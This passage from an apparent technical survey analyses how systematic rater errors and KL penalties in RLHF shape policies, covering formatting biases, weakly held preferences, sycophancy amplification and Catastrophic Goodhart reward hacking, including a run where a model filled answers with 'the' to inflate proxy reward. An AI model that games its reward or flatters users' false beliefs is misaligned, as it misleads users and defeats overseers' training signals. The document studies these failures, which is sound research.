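Formatting is easier to measure because a program can detect it. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) counted how often preferred and rejected answers contained features such as bold text and lists. Their human data come from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. The other two datasets in the table contain judgments by GPT-4.

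| Source of judgments | Bold text: preferred / rejected | Implied margin | Lists: preferred / rejected | Implied margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena users | 7.6% / 4.5% | 0.55 | 38.8% / 31.7% | 0.31 |
| GPT-4, overall preference (AlpacaEval) | 42.8% / 16.8% | 1.31 | 61.7% / 50.0% | 0.48 |
| GPT-4, separate scores for four qualities (UltraFeedback) | 3.2% / 2.6% | 0.19 | 34.5% / 27.9% | 0.31 |

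Each implied margin is the log of the ratio of two odds: the odds that a preferred answer has the feature and the odds that a rejected one does. The calculation assumes the two answers in a pair use formatting independently. It also doesn't adjust for quality, so if better models use more bold text, part of the margin reflects better content.

A second test, by Zhang and colleagues, came closer to isolating the effect of formatting. They removed a feature from answers that contained it and asked GPT-4 Turbo to compare the two versions, using 200 pairs per feature. With ties counted as half a win, it preferred the version with bold text 89.5 per cent of the time, the one with emojis 86.75 per cent and the one with lists 75.75 per cent. A reward model that learned these average preferences would have margins of 2.14, 1.88 and 1.14. GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and newer judges may have different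 biases.

A preference for formatting can be reasonable, since a list can make instructions easier to follow, but it becomes a mistake when formatting outweighs content. Suppose raters would choose an honest answer over a false one 80:20 if both were plain text, a log-odds lead of 1.39. If the effects add, putting the false answer in bold would reduce that lead to 0.84 with the Chatbot Arena margin, and the honest answer would still win 70:30. With GPT-4 Turbo's margin of 2.14, the false answer would win about 68 per cent of the time.

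A reward model can learn a preference like this from very few comparisons. Zhang and colleagues removed every answer with lists from a training set, and the resulting reward model was almost indifferent to lists, favoring the version with one in 51 per cent of test pairs. Adding comparisons equal to 0.7 per cent of the data, all favoring lists, raised the figure to 77.5 per cent. The same proportion of comparisons favoring bold text raised the figure for bold from 57.5 to 88 per cent. The rest of the data contained nothing about these features, so it couldn't weaken the new preference. Policies trained with these biased reward models used more bold text and lists.

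### Weakly held preferences

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly raters hold the preferences they report. Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf. After half of the comparisons, they saw their chosen answer on a new screen and had to explain their choice. Four times per person, the screen instead showed the answer they had rejected, presented as their choice. They objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, leaving 91 per cent undetected.

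Some raters may have remembered more than this suggests. In 69 cases, the explanation described the answer they had originally chosen, though they didn't report a swap. In 42 cases, they defended the substitute by pointing to its content, and in the other 71, their explanation was too vague to match to either answer.

The 91 per cent is not an error rate for preference labels, because the experiment switched the answers after raters had chosen and ordinary rating tasks don't. The experiment does suggest that many of the choices were close calls. These raters agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1 per cent of the time. If every pair had the same underlying split of opinion, and the labels came from similar raters, that rate of agreement would imply a split of about 67:33, or a typical margin of about 0.7 in either direction. A systematic preference for bold text worth 0.55 is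 large relative to that margin.

Wu's results cannot show whether mistakes on close calls are random or systematic. Raters without a firm preference might choose almost at random, or they might be easily swayed by a response's length or tone.

In a separate experiment, Wu flipped labels at random and trained reward models on the noisy labels. For a model with 86 million parameters, the average margin between preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16 per cent of labels were wrong. For one with 2 billion parameters, the margin halved at about 33 per cent. The misclick formula predicts that a small margin will halve at 25 per cent and a large one sooner, so the bigger model's margin shrank less than predicted. But the formula assumes a perfect fit to unlimited data, and each of these models made only one pass through a finite dataset.

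Accuracy was a poor warning sign. Flipping 10 per cent of labels reduced the smaller model's accuracy by just 0.9 percentage points, and flipping 30 per cent by 4.5.

The damage depended on which labels were wrong. Flipping 30 per cent of the labels at random reversed about 20 per cent of the smaller model's preferences between test answers. Flipping labels on the 30 per cent of pairs with the largest margins reversed 23 per cent, while flipping those on the 30 per cent with the smallest margins reversed 40 per cent. Consistent errors on close calls therefore did about twice as much damage as the same number of random errors.

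With half the labels flipped at random, they contained no information about which answer was better. The smaller model's scores still tended to rise with answer length, with a rank correlation of 0.39. When Wu used a reward model trained on these labels to choose the best of up to 64 answers, the scores it gave the chosen answers kept rising with the number of candidates. But a reward model trained on the original labels scored those answers no higher than random picks.

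### Errors that could be either kind

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, examined a reward model trained partly on hh-rlhf and found that it scored the rejected answer higher in 26 per cent of the dataset's pairs. They also compared it with an earlier version not trained on the dataset. Both versions disagreed with the human label on 18 per cent of pairs. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label only 34 per cent of the time for those pairs, compared with 86 per cent where both versions agreed with it.

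One explanation is that many of the disputed labels are misclicks or close calls, and the researchers attribute part of the disagreement to noisy data. Another is that the reward model and GPT-4 Turbo share a bias that the human raters lacked. One label per pair isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, but having several independent raters judge the disputed pairs would help.

A rater's errors might also change with her working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that prolonged stress or distressing material could change which answers raters reward. They give a plan for testing this hypothesis but have not measured the effect. They note that most public evidence of strain among annotation workers comes from content moderation and safety labeling, with much less from comparing answers.

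Their model gives each answer a reward that depends on the rater's state, and the reward model learns from the average of the resulting choices. In an invented example, suppose raters choose the rater-pleasing answer 45 per cent of the time when calm and 65 per cent when under strain. The overall margin would become positive once more than a quarter of the judgments came from raters under strain. If half did, raters would choose the rater-pleasing answer 55 per cent of the time, for a margin of 0.2.

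Changes in raters' state would act like random error if they were independent and pushed ratings in different directions. They would cause systematic error if strain were common and usually pushed ratings the same way. Raters who shared a workplace might also make similar mistakes at the same time, so their agreement would be weak evidence that they were right.

The proposed audit looks for signs of rater strain in the answers of publicly available models, including how quickly and strongly they offer emotional validation. Several other parts of training could produce the same style, so finding it would not show that rater strain was the cause. Testing some of the predictions requires private data from the companies that collect ratings.

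### What reduces systematic error

Collecting several judgments per pair helps only if most raters are right. When each rater has a 70 per cent chance of choosing the honest answer, a majority vote of five chooses it 84 per cent of the time. On Rater A's difficult prompts, where 70 per cent of choices go to the wrong answer, the same vote would choose wrongly 84 per cent of the time. Training on the majority labels would nearly double the margin in favour of the wrong answer, from 0.85 to 1.64.

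More careful raters can greatly reduce a systematic error. In the assertive answers that Hosking and colleagues studied, the researchers reported factual errors about eleven times as often as the crowdworkers did. This is the strongest evidence here that better checking helps, but it's unclear which part of the checking made the difference. The researchers were not independent experts, and they may have had more knowledge, more time or more interest in the result.

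Crowdworkers may have missed errors because they had too little time. They had access to information, since the instructions told them to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia. But the job paid £0.60 for checking two answers for errors, and median earnings across the experiments were over £13 an hour. At that rate, a worker would spend less than three minutes on each pair, which is not long to check every claim in both answers.

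What developers ask raters to do also matters. Hosking and colleagues found that overall scores tracked nearly every type of error more closely when raters had first checked for specific errors. GPT-4's judgments show a similar pattern. Its implied margin for bold text was 1.31 when it gave an overall preference and 0.19 when it scored four qualities separately, including truthfulness. But these margins come from two datasets with different answers, so the instructions may not explain the whole difference.

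Wording can also change which answers a trained reward model selects. Sharma and colleagues began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. The Claude 2 reward model then selected less sycophantic answers than it did without the exchange.

Replacing people with AI judges replaces one set of errors with another. GPT-4 preferred bold text more strongly than Chatbot Arena users did, and it favored emojis and links, which the users did not. AI judges can also be easily persuaded to change their choices. Wu asked fifteen models to choose between two answers, then told them that the other answer was much better and that they should reconsider. The thirteen models that received this test correctly gave in at a median rate of 91.4 per cent. A developer would not normally argue with a judge this way, but an opinion elsewhere in the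 prompt might have a similar effect. If that opinion came from the user who asked the question, the judge's mistakes would favor answers that agreed with the user.

Letting AI help human raters has a related risk. Si and colleagues, cited by Hosking and colleagues, found that people can rely too heavily on a model's convincing but wrong explanations. AI help would work best where the assistant's errors differ from the rater's.

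Developers can also correct the reward model directly if they know which feature raters overvalue. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to separate the part of its score that depended on formatting from the part that reflected quality. The share of test pairs in which it preferred the version with bold text fell from 89 to 54.5 per cent, and a similar correction for lists reduced the preference for them from 92.5 to 54 per cent. Accuracy on a standard test of reward models barely fell. Deleting every comparison that contained these formats also removed the bias, but it discarded 57 per cent of the data and made the reward model less accurate.

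The correction worked because a program can count bold words and list items. No program can reliably count the false claims in a confident medical answer, and penalizing all confident answers would also penalize the correct ones.

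## How a KL penalty sets the margin that rater-pleasing needs

Developers can correct a reward only for biases they know about and can detect. The KL penalty is the main restraint on the rest in the training objective. The objective has an exact optimum, so anyone who knows the margin a bias creates can calculate whether the penalty will contain it.

### The best policy under the penalty

For a single prompt, training looks for the distribution π that maximizes

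Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π₀(y)]

where r(y) is the reward of answer y. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this in a few lines. The derivation introduces a constant c, a Lagrange multiplier, to keep the probabilities summing to one. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

r(y) − β(ln[π(y) / π₀(y)] + 1) + c = 0

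Since β and c are the same for every answer, ln π(y) must equal ln π₀(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant. The best policy is therefore

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. In other words, the optimum multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and renormalizes.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) rewrites the objective for any policy π as β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π*, so no other policy does as well as π*.

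Consider a case with only two possible answers, one honest and one rater-pleasing. Moving a little probability from the honest answer to the rater-pleasing one increases expected reward at a rate of Δ. It also increases the KL penalty, at a rate of β times the distance the log-odds have already moved. The penalty's rate starts at zero and grows as the log-odds move, and the best policy is the one where it equals Δ. At that point the log-odds have moved by Δ/β.

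### How large the margin must be

Suppose every rater-pleasing answer to a prompt gets the same reward, and every honest answer gets a reward lower by Δ. If p is the share of rater-pleasing answers at the optimum, then

p / (1 − p) = p₀ / (1 − p₀) × exp(Δ/β)

Rater-pleasing answers become the majority when the right-hand side exceeds one, which happens when

Δ > β ln[(1 − p₀) / p₀]

The table gives this threshold for several starting shares, along with the split in raters' choices that would produce it under the Bradley-Terry model.

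| Starting share p₀ | Threshold | Margin needed at β = 0.1 | Margin needed at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.20 × β | 0.22 (55:45) | 0.11 (53:47) |
| 1% | 4.60 × β | 0.46 (61:39) | 0.23 (56:44) |
| 0.1% | 6.91 × β | 0.69 (67:33) | 0.35 (59:41) |
| One in a million | 13.8 × β | 1.38 (80:20) | 0.69 (67:33) |

The rarity of a rater-pleasing answer gives little protection against it. Making the answer ten times rarer raises the threshold by only about 2.3β, while doubling β doubles the threshold. At the optimum, the model would give even a one-in-a-million answer more than half the time if four in five raters preferred it and β were just under 0.1, though training might never sample an answer that rare.

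Some of the biases measured in human raters are large enough to matter here. The agreement effect in Anthropic's comparison data corresponds to a margin of at most about 0.24. A margin of 0.24 would raise the share of agreeing answers from 1 per cent to about 10 per cent at a β of 0.1, and to about 55 per cent at 0.05. The margin of 0.55 for bold text among Chatbot Arena users would raise the share of answers with bold text from 1 per cent to about 71 per cent even at a β of 0.1.

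These figures assume that rewards are on the Bradley-Terry scale. If a developer divides all the scores by s before training, a KL weight of β acts like a weight of β × s on the original scale. For example, a β of 0.05 applied to halved scores is as strong as a β of 0.1 applied to the original scores.

A majority is a convenient marker, and the margin that takes the share to any other value q is the threshold plus β ln[q / (1 − q)]. With a starting share of 1 per cent and a β of 0.1, the share reaches 10 per cent at a margin of 0.24 and 90 per cent at 0.68, so most of the change happens over a fairly narrow range of margins.

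Dymetman derives the same relation for rewards of 0 or 1, such as those from a program that checks answers. He argues that developers should choose a target share of correct answers instead of a value for β, which has no transparent meaning. Getting 90 per cent of answers correct would require a β of 0.23 if the starting policy were correct 10 per cent of the time, and 0.45 if it were correct half the time. A developer could use the same calculation to keep an unwanted kind of answer below a chosen share. But the calculation requires p₀ and Δ, so it works only for a problem the developer has already noticed and measured.

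### Training as Bayesian updating

Bayesian inference multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability that the hypothesis gives to the evidence, then rescales. The best policy has the same form. The starting policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence from the reward, and π* is the posterior. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) argues that this is the right way to understand the best policy.

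Their appendix makes the comparison literal by shifting the rewards so that none is above zero and treating exp(r(y)) as the probability that answer y is optimal. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each answer given that it is optimal, and this posterior is π* with β set to one. Training looks for the closest approximation to the posterior among the policies that a network can represent. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof and notes that the result was already known in research that treats control as inference.

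Korbak and colleagues use this reading to explain why the penalty is needed. Without it, the best policy would give only the highest-scoring answer, or split its probability among answers tied for first, even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly. The reading also separates failures in which developers define the wrong target distribution from those in which the algorithm doesn't reach the right one. Systematic rater error is a failure of the first kind, so a better algorithm would only reproduce it more faithfully.

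The analogy also makes it clearer what a small β does to raters' choices. Since exp(Δ) equals the raters' odds, P/(1 − P), the optimum is

p / (1 − p) = p₀ / (1 − p₀) × [P / (1 − P)]^(1/β)

Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 makes raters' odds count ten times instead of once. The effect is the same as if ten independent witnesses had reported the same thing, even though raters who share a bias aren't independent. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise describes the update as modest when the penalty is strong and as approaching an update on "absolute truth" when it is weak.

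Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β. It also did not explain an observed regularity in how reward grows with KL divergence during training. The account describes where training ends up if it converges, but not how it gets there.

### Rater A under a penalty

On a tenth of prompts, Rater A prefers confident, wrong answers 70:30, a margin of 0.85. Suppose the starting policy gives such answers to 1 per cent of those prompts. At a β of 0.1 the threshold is 0.46, well below her margin. Her odds of 7 to 3, raised to the tenth power, are about 4,800. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 99 by that number gives about 48 to 1, which means 98 per cent of answers to those prompts are confident and wrong.

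| β | Multiplier on the odds | Share of rater-pleasing answers on the affected prompts | KL divergence on those prompts (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.3% | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 5.4 | 5.2% | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 69 | 41% | 1.22 |
| 0.1 | 4,800 | 98% | 4.41 |
| 0.05 | 23 million | over 99.9% | 4.61 |

To keep rater-pleasing answers in the minority on these prompts, β would have to be above 0.85/4.60, or about 0.18. Keeping them below 5 per cent would require a β of about 0.51.

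Such a large penalty would also hold back improvements. The optimum depends only on an answer's starting probability and its reward, so at a β of 0.2, a correct answer that starts at 1 per cent with a margin of 0.85 over its rivals would also reach only 41 per cent. The penalty limits the damage from Rater A's mistakes because it limits how much the policy learns from her on every subject, including those she judges well.

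Random errors can greatly weaken the effect of a rater's bias. If Rater A also misclicked on 20 per cent of comparisons, her margin on the affected prompts would fall to 0.49, just above the threshold, and the rater-pleasing share at a β of 0.1 would be 57 per cent instead of 98. Removing the misclicks without correcting her bias would therefore make the policy much worse on those prompts.

The damage is hard to see in the average KL divergence. At a β of 0.1, the shift produces a divergence of 4.4 nats on the affected prompts, but these are only a tenth of all prompts, so it adds 0.44 nats to the average. On the other prompts, the policy only drops an answer it gave 1 per cent of the time, which adds another 0.01 nats. If changes in style and format had already raised a run's average divergence to 5 nats, Rater A's error would account for less than a tenth of the new average.

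A weaker penalty would hardly increase this figure. Dymetman shows that as a kind of answer becomes universal, the KL divergence approaches a limit of −ln p₀, which is 4.61 nats for a starting share of 1 per cent. The affected prompts can therefore add at most 0.46 nats to the average, however far optimization goes, unless the policy also changes which rater-pleasing answers it gives.

Developers can limit the divergence directly by stopping training when its average reaches a chosen threshold. *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that explicit penalties often change little in practice compared with stopping this way. If nothing else in training added to the divergence, the threshold would have to be below about 0.17 nats to keep Rater A's preferred answers in the minority on the affected prompts.

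In a real run, other changes use the same KL allowance. Giving in to Rater A raises reward by about 0.82 units on each affected prompt and uses 4.4 nats, a gain of 0.19 units per nat. A looser cap would keep this change out only if other changes raised reward more per nat and used up the allowance first.

### When the policy cannot recognize the affected prompts

The optimum is set separately for each prompt, so reaching it requires a policy that can tell a medical question from a question about films. A policy that couldn't would have to give rater-pleasing answers equally often to both. Its reward would then depend only on the average margin across all prompts, and its best option would be to multiply its starting odds of a rater-pleasing answer by exp(average Δ/β).

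For Rater A the average margin is −1.89, because she strongly prefers honest answers on most prompts. A policy that had to behave the same way on every prompt would become almost perfectly honest, even on medical questions. It could not exploit her error, even though the reward model would have learned it.

Dilution protects less when raters are indifferent on the other prompts. If the margin is 0.85 on a tenth of prompts and zero on the rest, the average is 0.085. At a β of 0.1, this raises the share of rater-pleasing answers from 1 per cent to only 2.3 per cent, but it does so on every prompt. For most answers to become rater-pleasing, the margin on the affected tenth would have to be 4.6, which means that 99 per cent of raters would have to choose the wrong answer.

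Most policies would be somewhere in between, with a cue that picks out the affected prompts imperfectly. If a policy could treat all prompts containing the word "antibiotics" as a group, its answers to them would depend on the group's average margin. With Rater A's labels, rater-pleasing answers would become more common in the group if she erred on more than 72 per cent of its prompts, and would become the majority if she erred on more than 87 per cent. If she were indifferent on the other prompts, the threshold for a majority would fall to 54 per cent. A more capable model can find more accurate cues, so it is more exposed to the same rater's mistakes.

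In Dymetman's analysis, the best policy within any limited set is the one with the lowest KL divergence to π*, but it can look quite different from π*. His example uses sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 if the first and last symbols match. The policy chooses the last symbol by looking only at the second, so it can't check for a match directly. At a β of 0.2, the trained policy put 97 per cent of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it could produce by repeating symbols. At a β of 0.1, it put 97 per cent on 000 alone. The unrestricted optimum would have kept all nine matching sequences in their original proportions. A language model with similar limits might settle on a few stock ways of pleasing raters instead of the full range that the formula predicts.

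### From biased choices to a reward gap

Real answers of the same kind don't all get the same reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyze the effect of this variation in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, for prompts in which the user reveals a false belief. They divide the possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that don't, which they call corrections. Their theory assumes a reward model fitted to unlimited comparisons and a policy that reaches the exact optimum.

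They begin with the labels. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction can reveal which of the two kinds raters favor. For each such mixed pair, let P be the probability that raters choose the agreeing answer. The mixed-pair bias statistic is

B = average of ln[P / (1 − P)]

with the pairs drawn from the starting policy's own answers. If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, B equals the average reward of agreeing answers minus the average reward of corrections. It is the average margin on that prompt, calculated from the labels.

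B can be negative even when agreeing answers have a high win rate. Suppose nine tenths of agreeing answers each beat any correction 60 per cent of the time, but the other tenth are so fawning that raters reject them 99 per cent of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54 per cent of comparisons, yet B is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09. Shapira and colleagues prove that the win rate can be arbitrarily close to 100 per cent while corrections still have the higher average reward, because a few very one-sided losses can outweigh many wins.

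Raters' choices may not fit the Bradley-Terry model at all. In that case, the average reward gap is at least

B − ε / [δ(1 − δ)]

where ε is the model's average error in predicting choices on mixed pairs, and all the actual and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If the model were off by two percentage points on average and every probability were between 10 and 90 per cent, the allowance would be 0.22, so a B of 0.85 would still guarantee a gap of at least 0.63. A small B guarantees nothing. The researchers construct an example with four answers in which B is 0.32 but the fitted rewards favor corrections by 0.07.

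B measures a bias toward whatever the user believes, not toward one side of a debate. It can be positive both for users who think a claim is true and for users who think it is false, so a dataset with equal numbers of each won't cancel the bias. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may find agreement more supportive, or may share the user's misconception. They conjecture, but haven't tested, that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person is sure to share the misconception.

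### When rewards vary within each kind

The researchers' covariance theorem gives the effect of optimization on any feature of the answers. Let g be 1 if an answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. In terms of the penalty weight β (they use β for its inverse), the change in the feature's frequency on a prompt is

Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

where the covariance is taken over the starting policy's answers and Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the same answers. The feature becomes more common exactly when answers that have it tend to have higher values of exp(r/β).

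For agreement, this simplifies to a comparison of two averages. Let M_agree be the average of exp(r/β) over the starting policy's agreeing answers and M_correct the average over its corrections. Then the change in the share of agreeing answers is

p − p₀ = p₀(1 − p₀)(M_agree − M_correct) / Z

and optimization multiplies the starting odds by M_agree/M_correct. When rewards are uniform within each kind, this ratio is exp(Δ/β), as before.

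Shapira and colleagues note that the shift is proportional to p₀(1 − p₀), and they infer that a starting policy is effectively safe if it is confident of the facts whatever the user believes. This holds when optimization is weak but can fail when it is strong. In the Rater A example, p₀(1 − p₀) is only 0.0099, but at a β of 0.1 it is multiplied by about 98, so the share still rises by 97 percentage points.

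If β is large enough, only the average rewards matter. The change is approximately p₀(1 − p₀) times the average reward gap, divided by β, so it has the same sign as B whenever the Bradley-Terry model fits. With a smaller β, the highest rewards of each kind have more influence because exp(r/β) grows faster with r.

The fawning answers show how the average reward can mislead. If every correction has a reward of zero, the ordinary agreeing answers have a reward of 0.41 and the fawning ones −4.60. At a β of 0.1, the fawning answers have almost no weight, while each ordinary one has a weight of about 58. M_agree is about 52, and the share of agreeing answers rises from 1 per cent to 34 per cent, even though the average reward favors corrections. In this example, the gap in average reward correctly predicts whether agreement becomes more or less common only when β is above about 10, far higher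 than the values developers use.

Rare high rewards can also make honest corrections more likely. In a counterexample from Shapira and colleagues, every agreeing answer earns 1, while corrections usually earn 0 but occasionally earn much more. If one correction in a hundred earns 5, agreement gains at a β of 1, but at 0.5 the odds shift toward correction by a factor of 30. Heavy-tailed reward errors, which make extreme scores more common, make average rewards an even less reliable guide to which answers will gain.

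A parallel theorem covers best-of-n. The change in a feature's frequency is

n × Cov(g, U^(n−1))

where U is the probability that a fresh answer from the starting policy scores no higher than the one in question. The formula follows from the fact that an answer wins only if the other n − 1 candidates all score below it, and it is exact if there are no ties. Only the ranking of the answers matters, so best-of-n can favor agreement strongly even when the margins are tiny, provided that agreeing answers are consistently ranked higher.

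### Reward gaps in public reward models

To measure how often rewards favor agreement, Shapira and colleagues used questions from an existing test of sycophancy. In some, the user suggests an answer but admits to being unsure. In others, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, they generated 128 answers, half under a hidden instruction to support the user's position and half under an instruction to be accurate. They scored these answers with three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

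Agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. The proportion was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer, and the larger reward models did not do noticeably better than the smallest of the three. The reward favored corrections on most prompts, which fits the Rater A example better than it fits a general preference for agreement, although the affected share is three or four times as large as in that example.

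The percentages count positive gaps of any size. Even at the optimum, a small positive gap would make agreement only slightly more common. Agreement would become the majority response only if the gap exceeded the threshold for that prompt.

Some of the gaps may not reflect a preference for agreement. The two instructions could also have changed the answers' tone, and the researchers didn't control for length or sentiment. They acknowledge that the reward models may have preferred an encouraging style. Agreement also isn't always a mistake on these prompts. In one of them, the user asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue.

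The researchers then tested whether the gaps predict behavior. They split the prompts by whether the gap was positive or negative and applied best-of-n to a different model, which had no instruction to agree or correct. As n grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts with a positive gap and less sycophantic on prompts with a negative one.

The same reward model measured the gaps and selected the answers, so some agreement between the gaps and the selected answers was likely. But the gaps were measured on artificial answers from other models, and they still predicted the direction of change in ordinary answers. The average gap was a useful guide here, though it can fail in theory.

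The same model was also more sycophantic after PPO training than before. This is weaker evidence for the mechanism because the comparison pooled all the prompts and used an existing open-source model.

### The smallest correction

Shapira and colleagues also ask how to stop training from increasing sycophancy while changing as little else as possible. Of all the policies that agree with a false belief no more often than the starting policy does, they look for the one with the lowest KL divergence to the ordinary optimum π*. They prove that there is exactly one, and that training can reach it by subtracting a fixed amount λ from the reward of every agreeing answer:

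λ = max{0, β ln(M_agree / M_correct)}

When rewards are uniform within each kind and the margin is positive, λ equals Δ. On Rater A's difficult prompts, subtracting 0.85 from the reward of each rater-pleasing answer would bring their share back down from 98 to 1 per cent. In the example with fawning answers, λ is about 0.39 when β is 0.1, although a developer who looked only at average rewards would conclude that no correction was needed.

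The correction preserves the relative probabilities in π* among agreeing answers and among corrective answers. It also doesn't remove any sycophancy the starting policy already had. Calculating λ for each prompt would take a lot of computation and might not generalize to new prompts, so the researchers propose a single value that prevents an increase on average. With this value, sycophancy could still rise on some prompts if it fell on others.

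Any version needs a detector for agreement during training, such as a language-model judge, a small classifier, or a probe of the policy's internal activations. Shapira and colleagues warn that users often imply their beliefs without stating them, that answers can endorse a belief through selective framing, and that optimization may exploit the detector's mistakes.

Suppose the detector consistently misses a recognizable tenth of Rater A's preferred answers, perhaps those that agree only by implication. These answers keep their full reward, and at a β of 0.1 the optimum multiplies their probability relative to honest answers by 4,800. Rater-pleasing answers would then make up 83 per cent of answers to the affected prompts, and nearly all of them would be of the kind the detector misses. By the threshold formula, the detector would have to miss no more than about 2 per cent of Rater A's preferred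 answers to keep rater-pleasing answers in the minority.

The penalty must also apply only when the user is wrong, or it would discourage the policy from agreeing with users who are right. The correct answers to the researchers' test questions are known, but in ordinary training someone would have to establish which answers are correct. The researchers haven't trained a policy with their correction. They cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-n by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. No one has yet tested whether the smallest correction preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one.

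## Where a KL penalty stops protecting

The threshold formula treats the reward margin as a fixed number, but reward models can make much larger mistakes on rare answers. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models each answer's reward as its true value plus an error. Whether a KL penalty protects true value depends on how often very large errors occur and on whether errors are related to true value.

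### Rare, enormous errors

An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. Formally, e^(sx) × P(error > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every s above zero. Financial returns are one example, because the largest gains and losses are far larger than ordinary ones. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed, because extreme values quickly become too rare to matter.

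Kwa and colleagues prove that when rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average reward at almost no KL cost. Their construction starts with a high reward t and a number c. Let F(t) be the probability that an answer from the starting policy scores above t. The new policy raises that probability to c/t and otherwise keeps answers in their original proportions. Since a share c/t of its answers score more than t, its average reward rises by about c or more. The KL divergence is at most

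(c/t) × ln[1/F(t)]

With a heavy tail, ln[1/F(t)] grows more slowly than t, so increasing t brings the divergence toward zero while the gain in reward remains. The table uses c = 10 and compares a heavy tail, F(t) = 1/t³, with a light one, F(t) = e^(−t).

| t | New share of answers above t | KL divergence, heavy tail (nats) | KL divergence, light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
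| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In every row, the average reward rises by about 15 with the heavy tail and 10 with the light one. The heavy-tailed policy in the last row alters only one answer in 100,000, so its average true value hardly changes unless those answers are extraordinarily good. If true value is light-tailed, the policy's average true value approaches the starting policy's as the divergence goes to zero.

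Raising β, the weight on the KL penalty, doesn't solve the problem when the reward r is heavy-tailed. The formula for the best policy divides by the average of exp(r/β) under the starting policy. For a heavy-tailed reward, that average is infinite at any β, so there is no best policy.

The proof shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. In the last row, the starting policy would give an answer scoring above t only once in 10¹⁸ tries. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both grow during training, possibly along with true value. They also note that the problem can't occur if the reward is bounded. A reward model that reads texts of limited length does have a highest possible score, but its rewards can still look heavy-tailed over the range that matters.

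The researchers are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a target. Even when the divergence stays fixed, a policy can keep increasing its reward by making its rare exploits more extreme. To show this, they trained a one-billion-parameter model with PPO, adjusting β to aim for a divergence of 0.5 nats. The proxy reward included a heavy-tailed bonus for using the word "the". Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with more uses of "the" than usual. Later, "the" dominated its answers and the proxy reward passed a billion. Because the researchers built this error into the reward and left rewards unclipped, the run shows that this can happen, but not how often it does.

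### When a weaker penalty helps

If errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, weakening the penalty helps. Kwa and colleagues prove that the optimal policy's average true value then grows without bound as β approaches zero, provided there is no limit to how good an answer can be.

This happens because the best policy multiplies an answer's probability by exp[(value + error)/β], which is exp(value/β) times exp(error/β). When value and error are independent, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of true value, so true value rises just as it would with a perfect reward model. Suppose both are normally distributed with a variance of 1. At a β of 0.5, average true value and average error each rise by 2, and at 0.1 they each rise by 10, so half of the increase in reward is real in both cases.

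Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n selection with light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors. They drew true values and independent errors at random and selected the candidate with the highest sum of the two from up to 65,536 candidates. With normal errors, which are light-tailed, the selected candidate's true value kept rising with n. They tried six combinations with moderately heavy-tailed errors. In five, true value began to decline at around 100 to 1,000 candidates, and in the sixth it peaked near 100,000 at most before declining. With the heaviest-tailed errors, true value never rose much above zero.

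"Catastrophic Goodhart" tested two public reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one based on Pythia 1.4B, to find out whether errors are light-tailed or heavy-tailed in practice. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, as did the smaller model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. These tests measured rewards, not errors, but a light-tailed reward usually means a light-tailed error.

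Random samples give little information about very rare answers, so the researchers also ran an automated search for texts that Starling scored highly. The highest-scoring text got 2.2377, compared with a baseline of 0.3329 for Llama, but the natural log of its probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that gave this text 1 per cent of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a KL divergence of 0.01 × (1,339.7 + ln 0.01), or about 13.35 nats.

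The paper gives the resulting gain in average reward as 0.02571, but 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329) is only 0.0190. The printed gain matches a baseline of −0.3329, so a minus sign may be missing. The conclusion is the same either way. A gain of 0.0190 would outweigh the KL penalty only if β were below about 0.0014. With the same KL divergence of 13.35 nats, a policy could instead draw all its answers from the top one in 630,000 by reward. But the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and two small reward models are a limited sample.

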